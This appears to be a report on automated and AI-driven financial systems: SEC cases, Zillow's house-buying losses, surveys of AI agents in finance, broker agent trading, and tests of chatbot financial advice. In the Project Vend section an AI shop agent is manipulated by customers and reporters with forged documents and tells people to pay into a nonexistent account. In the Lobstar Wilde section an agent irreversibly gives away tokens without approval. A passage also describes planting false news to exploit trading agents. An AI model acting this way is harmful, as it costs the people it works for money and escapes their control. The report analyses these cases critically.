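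Researchers' pay depended on how their models performed. Reuters' Jonathan Stempel reported that prosecutors accused Wu of gaining $23.5 million this way and described Wu as a fugitive. These remain allegations. Two Sigma told InvestmentNews that it had reported the problem itself in 2023 and promptly repaid the clients who had lost money. It repaid $165 million, and its two advisory companies each agreed to a $45 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

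### Missed tax savings at Betterment

Robo-advisers serve ordinary savers, who are less able than institutions to investigate odd results. Betterment, one of the largest in the United States, offers automated tax-loss harvesting. Suppose a client pays $10,000 for a fund that falls to $9,000. The software sells it and buys a similar fund, so the client's investments hardly change, but the client has a $1,000 loss to deduct from taxable gains elsewhere. At a 15% tax rate, that saves $150 this year. Some of that tax is only delayed, because the new fund has a lower purchase price and will produce a larger taxable gain later.

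US tax rules disallow the loss if the investor buys a "substantially identical" investment within 30 days, which makes the transaction a wash sale. Software that harvests losses therefore has to track everything else the client buys. Wealthfront, another robo-adviser, told clients it would monitor their accounts for wash sales but did not, according to the SEC (2018).

Betterment's problems mostly led it to harvest too little. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) traces about $4 million of lost tax benefits to these causes:

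| Problem | Period | Accounts or clients affected | Lost tax benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betterment checked accounts every other day while still advertising daily checks | January 2016 to April 2019 | About 25,000 | $1.9 million |
| A rule to avoid wash sales blocked some harvesting for clients with more than one portfolio strategy, who weren't told | September 2017 to January 2019 | At least 3,200 | $1 million |
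| Two coding errors switched harvesting off for clients who had switched it on | November 2015 to January 2019 | At least 700 | $1.1 million |

The less frequent checks cost about $76 a client on average, too little for most people to notice over three years. The coding errors cost around $1,570 an account, but to detect them a client would have had to notice that something had not happened. Betterment's own monitoring found neither error. One came to light after a client asked a question in June 2018, and the other after an outside investment adviser asked one the following January.

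Betterment wrongly concluded that the first error had harmed nobody, so it did not tell the other affected clients. It knew that the second error had lasted nearly three years, but its e-mails mentioned only missed opportunities in 2018, and it credited clients with about $28,600. In the 2023 settlement, Betterment agreed to pay $9 million, which went into a fund for affected clients. The median payment was likely to be under $100, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Betterment to Pay $9M SEC Fine for Tax Loss Harvesting Misstatements* (2023).

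### Schwab's cash holdings

Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser launched in 2015, charged no advisory fee but kept part of every client's money in cash at Schwab's own bank, which could earn more on the deposits than it paid the client. The arrangement was public from the start. In the month before the period covered by the SEC's case, Shidler (2015), in *Schwab tells the SEC its robo-advisor has a 30 basis-point fee*, reported that cash would make up 7% to 30% of a portfolio and that critics expected it to hold back returns.

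According to the SEC, Schwab's own analysis had found that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk. Clients did not know this, and Schwab's disclosures from March 2015 to November 2018 attributed the cash level to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". Three Schwab companies settled in June 2022 for $186.5 million, which a database at NYU Law divides into $45.9 million of disgorgement (giving up gains), $5.6 million of interest and a $135 million penalty.

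Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC* defends cash as "a key component of any sound investment strategy" and says hundreds of thousands of people have benefited from the service. Cash can protect a saver when shares fall, but the SEC's finding compared portfolios with equal risk and came from Schwab's own data, so it deserves more weight than a general defence of holding cash. To support its claim that clients benefited, Schwab would need to compare what they earned with what they would otherwise have earned.

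Betterment gained nothing obvious from its coding errors and fixed them soon after learning of them. Schwab's software worked as designed, so testing it against its specification would have found no fault. Finding a conflict of interest like Schwab's requires comparing the client's likely return with that of a similar portfolio and checking who receives the difference.

Real cases can involve both mistakes and conflicts of interest. AXA Rosenberg's conversion error was accidental, but its managers had a reason to hide it. Transamerica's portfolios contained arithmetic errors and also an automatic rule that cut their shareholdings when markets became volatile. The rule reduced the chance that insurers would have to pay out on guarantees they had sold with the portfolios. Aegon predicted that one portfolio with a 75% target for shares would hold an average of only 59% under a revised version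 of the rule. The SEC accepted that the rule may have protected investors in falling markets, but the rule also reduced their gains in rising ones, and the prospectuses had not led them to expect it.

### What half a percentage point costs over 30 years

Suppose a saver's investments earn 5% a year, but the adviser keeps a tenth of the account in cash that earns no interest. The whole account then earns 4.5%, which on $100,000 is $500 less in the first year than if all of it were invested.

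| | At 5% | At 4.5% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | $105,000 | $104,500 | $500 |
| After 10 years | $162,900 | $155,300 | $7,600 |
| After 30 years | $432,000 | $375,000 | $57,000 |

The saver ends up with about 13% less. A coding error or an undisclosed fee that took half a percentage point a year would cause the same loss. Correcting the problem after three years would still leave the account about $6,100 short at the end, unless the saver also received a repayment of roughly $1,650 at the time of the correction. Cash also makes an account steadier, so a fair test compares a real portfolio with one of equal risk, as Schwab's analysis did.

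### Zillow's house purchases

The property website Zillow made a similar mistake with its own money. Its Zillow Offers business, which began in 2018, used price forecasts to decide what to pay for houses, then renovated and resold them. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 houses and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced a write-down of about $304 million on houses it now expected to sell for less than it had paid. It expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had yet to buy. Zillow closed its home-buying business and planned to cut a quarter of its staff. Larger figures in the press include other costs. Inman (2021), for example, reported a $422 million loss for the whole segment that bought and sold homes.

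The write-down equals about $31,000 for each house bought that quarter. Zillow was reportedly offering about 7,000 houses to investors for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so its forecasts may have been about 8% too high. An error of that size can easily exceed the profit from reselling a house, though it would be tolerable in a website's rough estimate of a home's value.

Zillow changed its explanation within weeks. When it stopped signing new purchases in October, it cited a backlog of renovations and "operational capacity constraints", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). In November, chief executive Rich Barton said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* adds that the company found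 prices too hard to predict six months or more ahead and that the business needed too much capital.

These explanations are compatible. A renovation backlog delays resales, so the forecast has to reach further ahead. Zillow was also buying three houses for every one it sold, so it added thousands of purchases before it could tell from resales whether its earlier prices had been right.

Other accounts put more of the blame on the market or on Zillow's eagerness to grow. Fortune (2021) cited Bank of America data on homes priced from $250,000 to $500,000, the range where Zillow seemed most active. Annual growth in the number sold had dropped from 48% in May 2021 to about 3%. The market was cooling, but less suddenly than these figures suggest, because the May 2021 growth was measured against May 2020, when the pandemic had held sales down. The figures also cover the number of sales, not prices.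 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) said Zillow had misread a frothy market and overpaid. Shareholders who later sued Zillow alleged that it had raised its pricing model's offers so that it could buy more houses. If they are right, a better forecast alone would not have prevented the losses.

A company whose forecasts are right on average can still lose money when sellers know more than it does. Suppose its model values two similar houses at $400,000, but one is worth $380,000 and the other $420,000. The owner of the better house is more likely to refuse the offer, so the company is more likely to buy the worse one. This effect is called adverse selection. Zillow's published totals aren't detailed enough to show how much it contributed to the company's losses.

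### Who found the faults, and when

| Case and fault | Began | Who found it, and when | How long clients were not told | Loss | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AXA Rosenberg:** unconverted risk figures | April 2007 | An employee, June 2009 (26 months) | 3 years, including over 9 months after discovery | $216.8 million | $216.8 million |
| **Transamerica/Aegon:** more than 50 model errors | 2011 | Aegon's validation, summer 2013 (about 2 years) | Still not told in spring 2015; the SEC's order came in August 2018 | No figure in the order | $97.6 million, including penalties |
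| **Two Sigma:** unauthorised model changes | November 2021, through weaknesses known by March 2019 | Two Sigma, 2023 (up to 21 months) | Up to about 2 years; the firm reported the problem in 2023 | At least $165 million | $165 million |
| **Schwab:** undisclosed cost of cash | March 2015 | Schwab's own analysis; no error to discover | 44 months, to November 2018 | Schwab gave up $45.9 million of gains | $186.5 million, including penalty |
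| **Betterment:** missed tax-loss harvesting | November 2015 | For the coding errors, a client (31 months) and an outside adviser (33 months) | Up to 39 months for the reduced checks; some clients heard nothing before the SEC's order | About $4 million of tax benefits | $9 million penalty, paid to clients |
| **Zillow Offers:** overpriced purchases | July to September 2021 | Zillow, by 2 November 2021 (at most 4 months) | Shareholders heard about two weeks after Zillow had blamed capacity | $304 million written down, more expected | None; Zillow lost its own money |

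Zillow found its problem much sooner than the firms that managed other people's savings. It had to value its unsold houses for its quarterly accounts, and each resale gave it a price to compare with the forecast. A client whose portfolio earns 4% cannot make such a comparison, because nobody can observe what a correct model would have earned. Zillow also had its own money at risk, though Two Sigma, a sophisticated firm, left a known weakness unfixed for years. Six cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

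### Faults nobody found and systems that worked

Enforcement cases include only faults that someone found. A client and an outside adviser exposed Betterment's coding errors by asking questions. If neither had asked, the errors might still have been running when the SEC investigated. A fault that costs every client $20 a year may never prompt a question. As with trading failures, the number of public cases is a poor guide to how often software goes wrong. That number also depends on the regulator's capacity, and Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year End Update* (2026) describes a significant reduction in the SEC's workforce during 2025.

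The cases also provide little evidence about systems that worked. More than 275,000 Betterment accounts had used tax-loss harvesting by January 2023, and the two coding errors affected about 760. A faulty robo-adviser can still leave a client better off than their previous investments would have. For example, someone who owns shares in only two companies can lose half their savings if one of them fails, while a fund that owns shares in hundreds would lose very little.

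*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studied investors at an Indian brokerage that introduced an automated portfolio tool. Investors who had owned few different shares became better diversified, and their portfolios fluctuated less and earned better returns. Those who were already well diversified gained much less and traded more, which can add to costs. In both groups, the tool reduced common mistakes such as chasing recent price rises and selling winners while holding on to losers. The study compared the tool with investors picking their own shares, so it doesn't show that the tool would do better than a cheap index fund.

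*Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020) found a similar pattern among clients of a large US service that combined software with human advisers. These clients had previously managed their own investments, and the service moved them from individual shares and expensive funds into low-cost index funds. Inexperienced investors and people who had kept a lot of their money in cash were among those who gained most.

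## AI agents handling real money: incidents, live trials and surveys

LLM agents now handle real money, but in most financial firms a person still makes the trade or payment. Some retail brokers give their customers' agents more freedom than banks give their own.

### How much firms delegate

The most detailed figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank and the FCA published on 26 October. It drew responses from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full version with detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for those 105 firms, which could report more than one kind of agent:

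| What the agents do | Share of firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with some autonomy, but need approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

Nearly half the firms let agents act within predefined rules, so the 2% figure that has attracted the most attention understates how often agents act without someone approving each step. Letting agents act this way is safe only if the rules are good and someone notices when they no longer fit the situation.

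Few firms used agents for the most sensitive decisions. At most 9% used them, or planned to in the following year, for tasks such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. Productivity and coding agents were the most common types. About 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). This presumably refers to newer AI systems, not to conventional trading algorithms.

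### Systems that firms buy but do not understand

Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the UK survey, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of those that firms rated as highly material, up from 35%. Firms understand these systems much less well than their own. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, but only 24% did for systems from suppliers. For highly material systems from suppliers, 81% relied on the suppliers' assurances and contracts, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

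A contract can make a supplier pay for a fault, but it doesn't help the firm find the fault. AXA Rosenberg took 26 months to find a conversion error in code its own programmers had written. A bank that rents a language model usually can't inspect it, and the supplier may update the model after the bank has finished testing. Only around half of the firms reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their AI systems, so many could miss such a change.

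Firms also rely on a small number of suppliers. The three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported, and the three largest providers of access to AI models accounted for 54%. Many firms said their cloud services were both critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving. A faulty update at one supplier could therefore disrupt many firms at once.

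### Hong Kong, and why the surveys disagree

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) surveyed 20 large financial firms with 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. It found that 30% were using agents in their business and another 25% were piloting them, according to The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026). Both figures are much lower than the UK's 80%, even though the SFC picked large firms, which might be expected to adopt agents sooner.

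Definitions may explain part of the gap. According to 证券时报's *首份AI应用调查，香港证监会划四大监管重点，AI不能替人背锅* (2026), the SFC counted AI that can decide on and carry out steps towards a goal, including using data or tools and acting with limited human instruction once authorised. The UK's 80% includes agents that only support human decisions. The Hong Kong firms used agents mostly to find information, draft documents, write software and run routine operations, but also for some trading-related activities, and 90% had connected AI tools of some kind to their internal systems.

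Other surveys differ even more:

| Survey | Firms using agents | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, 2026 | 80% | 2% allow broad autonomy |
| SFC, Hong Kong, July to August 2026 | 30% | Another 25% are piloting agents |
| Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research, January to July 2026 | 13% | Another 56% plan to introduce agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 62% | 93% of these give agents autonomy |

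The third row comes from *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (Zhou, 2026), and the last from CIO Dive. The UK's 2% and the Cloud Security Alliance's 93% must measure different things. An agent that sorts invoices by itself might count as autonomous in one survey and as following predefined rules in the other.

The samples are also small. Two of the 105 British firms had broadly autonomous agents, which would be consistent with a true share of about 0.5% to 7% if the firms were a random sample. The SFC's 30% is six firms out of 20, which on the same assumption gives a range of roughly 15% to 52%. Neither sample was random, so the real uncertainty is larger and harder to calculate. Legal 500 cautions that the UK results describe only the participating firms.

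All of these surveys rely on what firms report about themselves. A bank answering its regulator has some reason to look careful, and its head office may not know about every agent that staff have set up. The percentages are also shares of firms, not of money. A bank with one experimental agent counts the same as a bank with hundreds, although the ten largest respondents in the UK survey accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported.

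### Brokers that let customers' agents trade

Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, opened its platform to customers' own AI agents on 27 May 2026. Customers connect an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models use outside software. The agent can look up prices, check the customer's holdings, simulate an order to see any warnings, and place or cancel real orders. At first it could only buy shares and sell those it had bought (Robinhood, *Trading with your agent*). In its launch statement, Robinhood (2026) promised to add options, cryptocurrency and futures later. It also introduced a virtual credit card that an agent can use for shopping, up to a limit the customer sets.

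In late September, Robinhood began offering ready-made agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes a demonstration in which the user named an agent, chose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gave it instructions in plain English, which could be as simple as buying $200 of Ford shares. A customer could also set up a "Loop" to check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions were met, or to look for opportunities overnight. In October, Robinhood's product page still listed continuous and scheduled trading as "coming soon".

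By then, customers had opened over 150,000 accounts for agents through the earlier, more technical service. Robinhood also said that agents were "transacting" on its platform nearly 30 million times a day. That would be about 200 times a day for each account. The 30 million probably includes requests for prices and balances as well as trades, so it is a poor measure of how much money agents move.

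Robinhood has built in several protections, and each one leaves something to the customer:

| Protection | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The agent can trade only with money the customer has put there | The agent can lose all of it |
| Trade approvals, on by default for Robinhood's own agents | The customer sees each order before it goes out | The customer can choose to let the agent trade without asking |
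| Limit on how much the agent can trade at a time | Stops a single huge order | Many small orders can still add up |
| Alerts and a disconnect button | The customer can follow trades and stop the agent | Someone has to notice in time |

A limit on trade size works well against mistakes like Citigroup's but poorly against an agent that trades too often. Suppose an agent has $5,000, can trade at most $500 at a time, and trades a share with a spread of 0.1%. Buying and immediately selling $500 of the share costs about 50 cents. If the agent does this 200 times in a day, it loses $100, or 2% of the account, without breaking the limit.

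The separate account is the strongest of these protections, because it caps the loss at the deposit as long as the agent can only buy shares with cash. That cap would be less reliable with complex options strategies, which Robinhood warns can lose more than the original investment. The separate account also doesn't stop the agent from reading the customer's other Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances and past orders, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. Robinhood's security no longer covers that information once it reaches the company that runs the AI model.

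One of Robinhood's suggested instructions is to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". Such shares may have thin order books, and a false story about a small company is easy to spread. Someone who already owned the shares could plant a story and then sell at a higher price to the agents that act on it. An agent that picks obscure shares from the news is an obvious target for this scheme, although there is no public evidence that it has happened on Robinhood.

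Under Robinhood's terms, customers bear any losses from outside agents' decisions. The company says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents. It warns that they may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time", yet it makes customers responsible for monitoring them. According to its launch statement, support staff can help resolve a dispute by comparing what the customer asked for with what the agent did. This could establish what happened, but it does not commit Robinhood to repaying anyone.

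Robinhood also argues that hosting an agent is not financial advice, and compares an agent's suggestions to something a customer hears from a friend or finds online. The comparison is weak when the agent places the order itself, because a friend's tip has no effect until the customer acts on it. Roberts describes the law as unclear. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, reports a proposal to cover such losses through escrow and insurance.

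Other brokers and exchanges offer similar connections, including eToro, Public and Coinbase, according to Roberts. Two cryptocurrency exchanges appear in the AI incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The monitor's summaries are AI-generated, so they are weaker evidence than a company's own terms. OECD's *Gemini Launches AI-Driven Agentic Trading on Crypto Exchange* describes a service that lets customers connect ChatGPT or Claude to their trading accounts (this Gemini is unrelated to Google's AI model). According to OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade*, Binance, a much larger exchange, built no loss limits into its service. Customers can restrict an agent by setting limits on a subaccount, but if they set none, an agent that misreads an instruction can keep losing until the money it controls runs out.

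Most investors may not want AI to manage their investments entirely on its own. In a Citi survey of 1,053 Hong Kong investors, only 4% of those with less than HK$1.5 million (about US$190,000) let it do so, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong AI adoption hits 92pc* (2026). But 4% of Robinhood's customers would be more than a million people.

### Alpha Arena: six models with $10,000 each

Brokers don't publish how their customers' agents perform, so the best-known live results come from a public contest. In October 2025 Nof1, an AI research company, gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency in a contest called Alpha Arena. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and let a trader take a position several times larger than the account. All six received the same kind of numerical market data and the same instructions, and traded without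 human help for about 17 days. Nof1's final standings in early November were:

| Model | Return | Trades, to the nearest ten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% | 40 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% | 40 |
| Grok 4 | −45% | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% | 240 |
| GPT-5 | −63% | 120 |

Together, the models turned $60,000 into about $43,000. Seventeen days of trading with borrowed money can't show which models trade best, although many people read the table as a ranking of skill, with the Chinese models on top.

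Luck alone could easily produce a table like Nof1's. Suppose none of the models has any skill, and each holds positions worth three times its account in coins whose prices typically move 3% a day. Each account then typically moves 9% a day, and over 17 days the random movements add up to about 9% × √17, or 37%. Six independent accounts that varied this much would end up, on average, about 94 percentage points apart from best to worst. The real gap was 85 points. The comparison is rough because the models changed their positions often and traded the same coins.

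Even if greater skill earned one model a percentage point a day more than another, a very large advantage, it would take nearly two years of trading in accounts this volatile to distinguish the difference clearly from chance. Both models would be obsolete by then. The models that Robinhood offered in September 2026 were already much newer than any of the six.

The trade counts are more useful than the returns because they record what the models did and depend less on which way the market went. Gemini traded about six times as often as the top three and paid roughly $1,300 in fees, or 13% of its starting money, so it needed to beat the market by that much just to break even. The two most active models also lost the most, though six accounts are too few to establish a pattern. Fees reduce the returns of any frequent trader, human or software.

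Nof1 ran a second contest in late 2025, this time in US shares. It ran four versions at once with different instructions, including one that let models see how their rivals were doing and one that pushed them to borrow heavily. An experimental version of Grok 4.20 came first overall, with a gain of about 12%, while most of the other models lost money. An earlier model from Grok's maker had placed fourth in the first contest. The newer model may have been better, but the different market, different instructions or luck could also explain the result. Running several versions helps separate a model's habits from one lucky position, but all the accounts traded over the same few weeks. In controlled tests, researchers can repeat the same market many times, which makes comparisons between models much more reliable.

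### Project Vend: an agent runs a shop

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested an AI agent on a broader job than trading. In Project Vend, which began in 2025 with the AI testing company Andon Labs, a Claude agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose what to stock, found suppliers, set prices and answered customers' messages, while people restocked the shelves.

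In the first phase, the agent lost money in ways a new shopkeeper would probably avoid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. It bought metal cubes because employees asked for them as a joke, then sold them for less than it paid. Customers talked it into discounts and free items. For a time, it told people to send payments to an account that did not exist.

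None of these losses was large, and no single sale would have triggered an alarm. The losses came mostly from the agent's tendency to please whoever was writing to it. Language models learn in training to be helpful to the person they are talking to, but a shopkeeper often has to refuse customers' requests.

For the second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent better records of customers and costs, and added a second agent to act as chief executive. The shop expanded to other cities, and loss-making weeks became much rarer. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The chief executive agent was of limited help. It approved most requests for lenient treatment, probably because it ran on the same kind of model and had the same weakness.

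The improved agent still made offers that could have got a business into trouble. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, until someone pointed out that US law bans onion futures. It also proposed hiring a security guard for less than the minimum wage.

The Wall Street Journal gave a version of the shop a harder test in its newsroom, where reporters set out to manipulate it. They persuaded it to give away goods, including a games console, and used forged company documents to undermine the AI agent acting as chief executive. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* reports losses of over $1,000.

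The agent had done better in Anthropic's offices than in the newsroom, where people wanted it to fail. Most of a company's suppliers send honest invoices, but a fraudster will keep trying different stories on its payment agent until one works, and can try the same story on every company that uses the same model. The newsroom trial is therefore a better guide to the worst case than to normal use. Neither trial measures how often a well-protected business agent would fail, and both used models that are now old.

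### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026 Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent that traded cryptocurrency and posted on X, gave away a large amount of money with no elaborate deception involved. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had created it. The agent had its own wallet, which held a large stock of a memecoin named after it, among other things. Memecoins are tokens that have no business behind them and whose price depends almost entirely on popularity.

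According to press reports at the time, events went like this:

1. A stranger on X asked the agent for four SOL, a cryptocurrency, then worth a few hundred dollars in all. The stranger claimed to need it for an uncle's medical treatment.
2. The agent decided to help, and to send some of its own memecoin.
3. It sent about 52 million tokens, around 5% of all that existed.
4. The blockchain recorded the transfer, which nobody could then reverse.
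5. The recipient sold the tokens for roughly $40,000.

OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* values the transfer at $441,000, while other reports gave about $250,000. Both figures multiply the number of tokens by a market price that was changing quickly. Neither accounts for the fact that selling 5% of a little-traded coin pushes its price down, so the recipient got only a fraction of the headline value. The real loss to Pash, the agent's owner, is probably closer to $40,000, since his own sales would have lowered the price too.

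The cause is also disputed. Some observers suspected that a decimal point error made the gift a thousand times too large. A thousandth of the transfer would have been worth roughly $250 to $440, which is close to what the stranger had asked for. Pash said instead that the agent's session had crashed and that, after restarting, the agent no longer had a correct record of its wallet, so it gave away tokens missing from that record. Pash could see the agent's logs and outsiders could not, which favours this account. But Pash also built the agent, and no independent investigator has published an analysis of the logs.

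Whether the cause was a decimal error or a lost memory, the agent could send its entire holding without anyone's approval. A limit of $1,000 per transfer would have stopped the payment, and a one-hour delay would have given Pash a chance to cancel it. Exchanges can sometimes cancel a mistaken share trade, and banks can sometimes recall a payment, but a blockchain transfer normally cannot be reversed.

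## Tests of AI advice on saving, investing and retirement

Far more people ask AI for financial advice than let it move their money. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults for *AI Financial Advice* and found that 48% had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the previous three months. They recruited from an online panel, so the figure for all adults may be lower. A chatbot that only advises can't give away a client's savings in one transfer, as Lobstar Wilde did with its owner's tokens, because the client still has to act. But it can give the same bad advice to many people.

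### Wrong facts

*ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* describes a September 2025 test in which the UK consumer group Which? put 40 common questions to six AI tools. Its experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Perplexity scored 71 out of 100, Google's AI Overviews 70, Gemini 69, Copilot 68, ChatGPT 64 and Meta AI 55. These scores also cover legal, health and travel questions, so a tool may have done better or worse on the financial questions alone.

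Researchers asked chatbots how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". An ISA is a UK account in which savings grow free of tax, and the annual limit on deposits is £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot did not correct the figure, and their advice could have led a saver to deposit £5,000 too much. When researchers asked how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity listed companies that charge high fees alongside the free government service.

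Answers can also be out of date. On 1 December 2025 the UK's protection for deposits in a failed bank rose from £85,000 to £120,000 per person. Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* reports that ChatGPT still gave the old figure when checked later. At worst, this error would make someone with £100,000 split it between two banks unnecessarily. If the limit had fallen, the same kind of error could have left savings unprotected.

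OpenAI responded to the September test by recommending ChatGPT's search tool and pointing to GPT-5, then its newest model. It has since released several more. Newer models with web search should do better on questions with one right answer that anyone can look up, such as the ISA limit.

### Advice that depends on one answer

Most investment questions have no single right answer. A suitable portfolio depends on the client's age, income, willingness to take risks and when they will need the money, and good advisers can disagree. Researchers therefore often change one detail about a client and measure how much the advice changes.

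Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, invented 1,000 clients and asked GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 to build each client a portfolio from 20 products. They then fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the recommendations from the clients' details. For most of the AI models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the weight, and income hardly mattered. The largest GPT-5.4 used the details more evenly. The portfolios were moderately diversified. Requiring the models to search the web first made the portfolios more diversified, but it also made the GPT-5.4 models give different clients more similar portfolios.

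Relying on one answer matters more because people answer inconsistently. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they would take. Given four possible answers, 41% chose a different one the second time. The researchers described 800 of these households to seven much newer models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Mistral Large 4, Grok 4.7, the Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol.

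| Difference between the two requests | Average change in the percentage a model put into shares |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 to 4.2 points |
| The risk answer, 2007 or 2009, across all households | 10.5 to 16.3 points |
| The risk answer, only in households that changed it | 24 to 35 points |

For someone with $100,000, a 30-point change moves $30,000 into or out of shares. If shares then fell by 40%, the answer they happened to tick would change their loss by $12,000. Three different wordings of the instructions changed a model's average swing by at most 2.5 points.

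Some people had good reason to change their answer, since the 2008 financial crisis came between the two interviews. But the advice changed about as much, by 11 to 18 points, when Bakshi and colleagues used answers that 171 people in Switzerland and Germany had given six months apart with no crisis in between. They don't claim that human advisers do better. They cite an experiment by Rumpf and colleagues in which an LLM was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as human advisers. But they also cite research showing that human advisers often give similar portfolios to very different clients.

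Warning the models that the risk answer was unreliable made most of them give steadier advice, but it also raised the average share allocation for clients who had refused to take any risk from 4% to 22%. A follow-up question worked much better. In a scripted test, a client picked an answer one level away from their previous one, which moved the advice by 33.5 points on average. When the adviser first asked about the change and the client said it was a mistake, the advice moved by only 1.9 points. When the client confirmed the change, the advice still followed it. Real clients will often reply less clearly than the script did, but a robo-adviser could easily add such a question.

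### Sex, age and background

Choukhmane and colleagues asked survey participants to write their own requests for advice and sent these to GPT-5.2. The model recommended putting more into shares when a man had written the request. The researchers then took requests that didn't reveal the writer's sex and added a label such as "I am a man" at random. About two-thirds of the gap in recommended holdings of diversified share funds came from differences in what men and women wrote, and the rest came from the label alone. Labels for race made almost no difference.

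Investing less in shares lowers risk as well as expected return, so it is not a mistake in itself. Giving a man and a woman different advice in response to identical requests is harder to justify.

Age is a legitimate reason for different advice, since a younger investor has longer to recover from a fall in share prices. At the highest level of risk tolerance, the seven models tested by Bakshi and colleagues put about 85% into shares for clients under 40 and 55% for those aged 60 or over. As a side effect, the advice to younger people was less stable, with an average swing of 20 points for households under 40 and 10 for those aged 60 or over.

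*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) tests for bias by caste, education and location as well as gender. It relies partly on another AI model to identify bias, and in several groups that model labeled 85% to 100% of cases as biased. Those groups had only 13 cases each, and the model may have labeled unbiased answers as biased.

### Following the advice for a lifetime

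Advice with these faults can still be better than what people do without it. Choukhmane and colleagues tested this by simulating 1,000 people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22. For each simulated year, they took a request written by someone of similar age, income and employment, and replaced the figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 answered, and a second model turned the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest. Random market returns, pay changes and job losses then determined the person's situation the following year.

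In real life, a third of the survey participants owned no shares, and more than a fifth of every age group had less than $10,000 in financial savings. Almost all the simulated people owned shares, mostly through diversified funds, and almost all had more than $10,000 by age 30. By retirement, about half held some crypto, gold or similar assets, but these usually made up only 2% to 3% of their wealth. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

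The advice was worse when people had bad luck. When simulated people lost their jobs and about half their income, the model had them cut their spending by about as much, even if they had plenty of savings. One of the main reasons to save is to get through such periods. The model also tended to advise on where to put new money without correcting portfolios that had come to hold too many or too few shares.

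### Retirement

Retirement mistakes are often costly because savers have little time to make up the loss and may not be able to undo the decision. Someone who transfers out of a pension that promises an income for life usually can't reverse the transfer. Paying more than the annual limit into an account can lead to a tax bill, and any allowance left unused at the end of the year may be lost. A retiree who withdraws too much may not notice for 15 years, and by then may be unable to go back to work.

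The best-known guide to retirement withdrawals comes from the financial planner William Bengen. *A 4% withdrawal rate for American retirement spending* (2025) explains that he used twentieth-century US data to estimate that a retiree could safely spend 4% of their savings in the first year, then raise the amount with inflation for 30 years.

Suppose someone retires at 65 with $500,000 and withdraws the same inflation-adjusted amount at the start of each year. Their investments earn 3% a year above inflation, except that in one version they lose 30% in the first year.

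| Yearly withdrawal | Age when money runs short, with steady returns | Age when money runs short, after a first-year fall |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (4%) | 109 | 88 |
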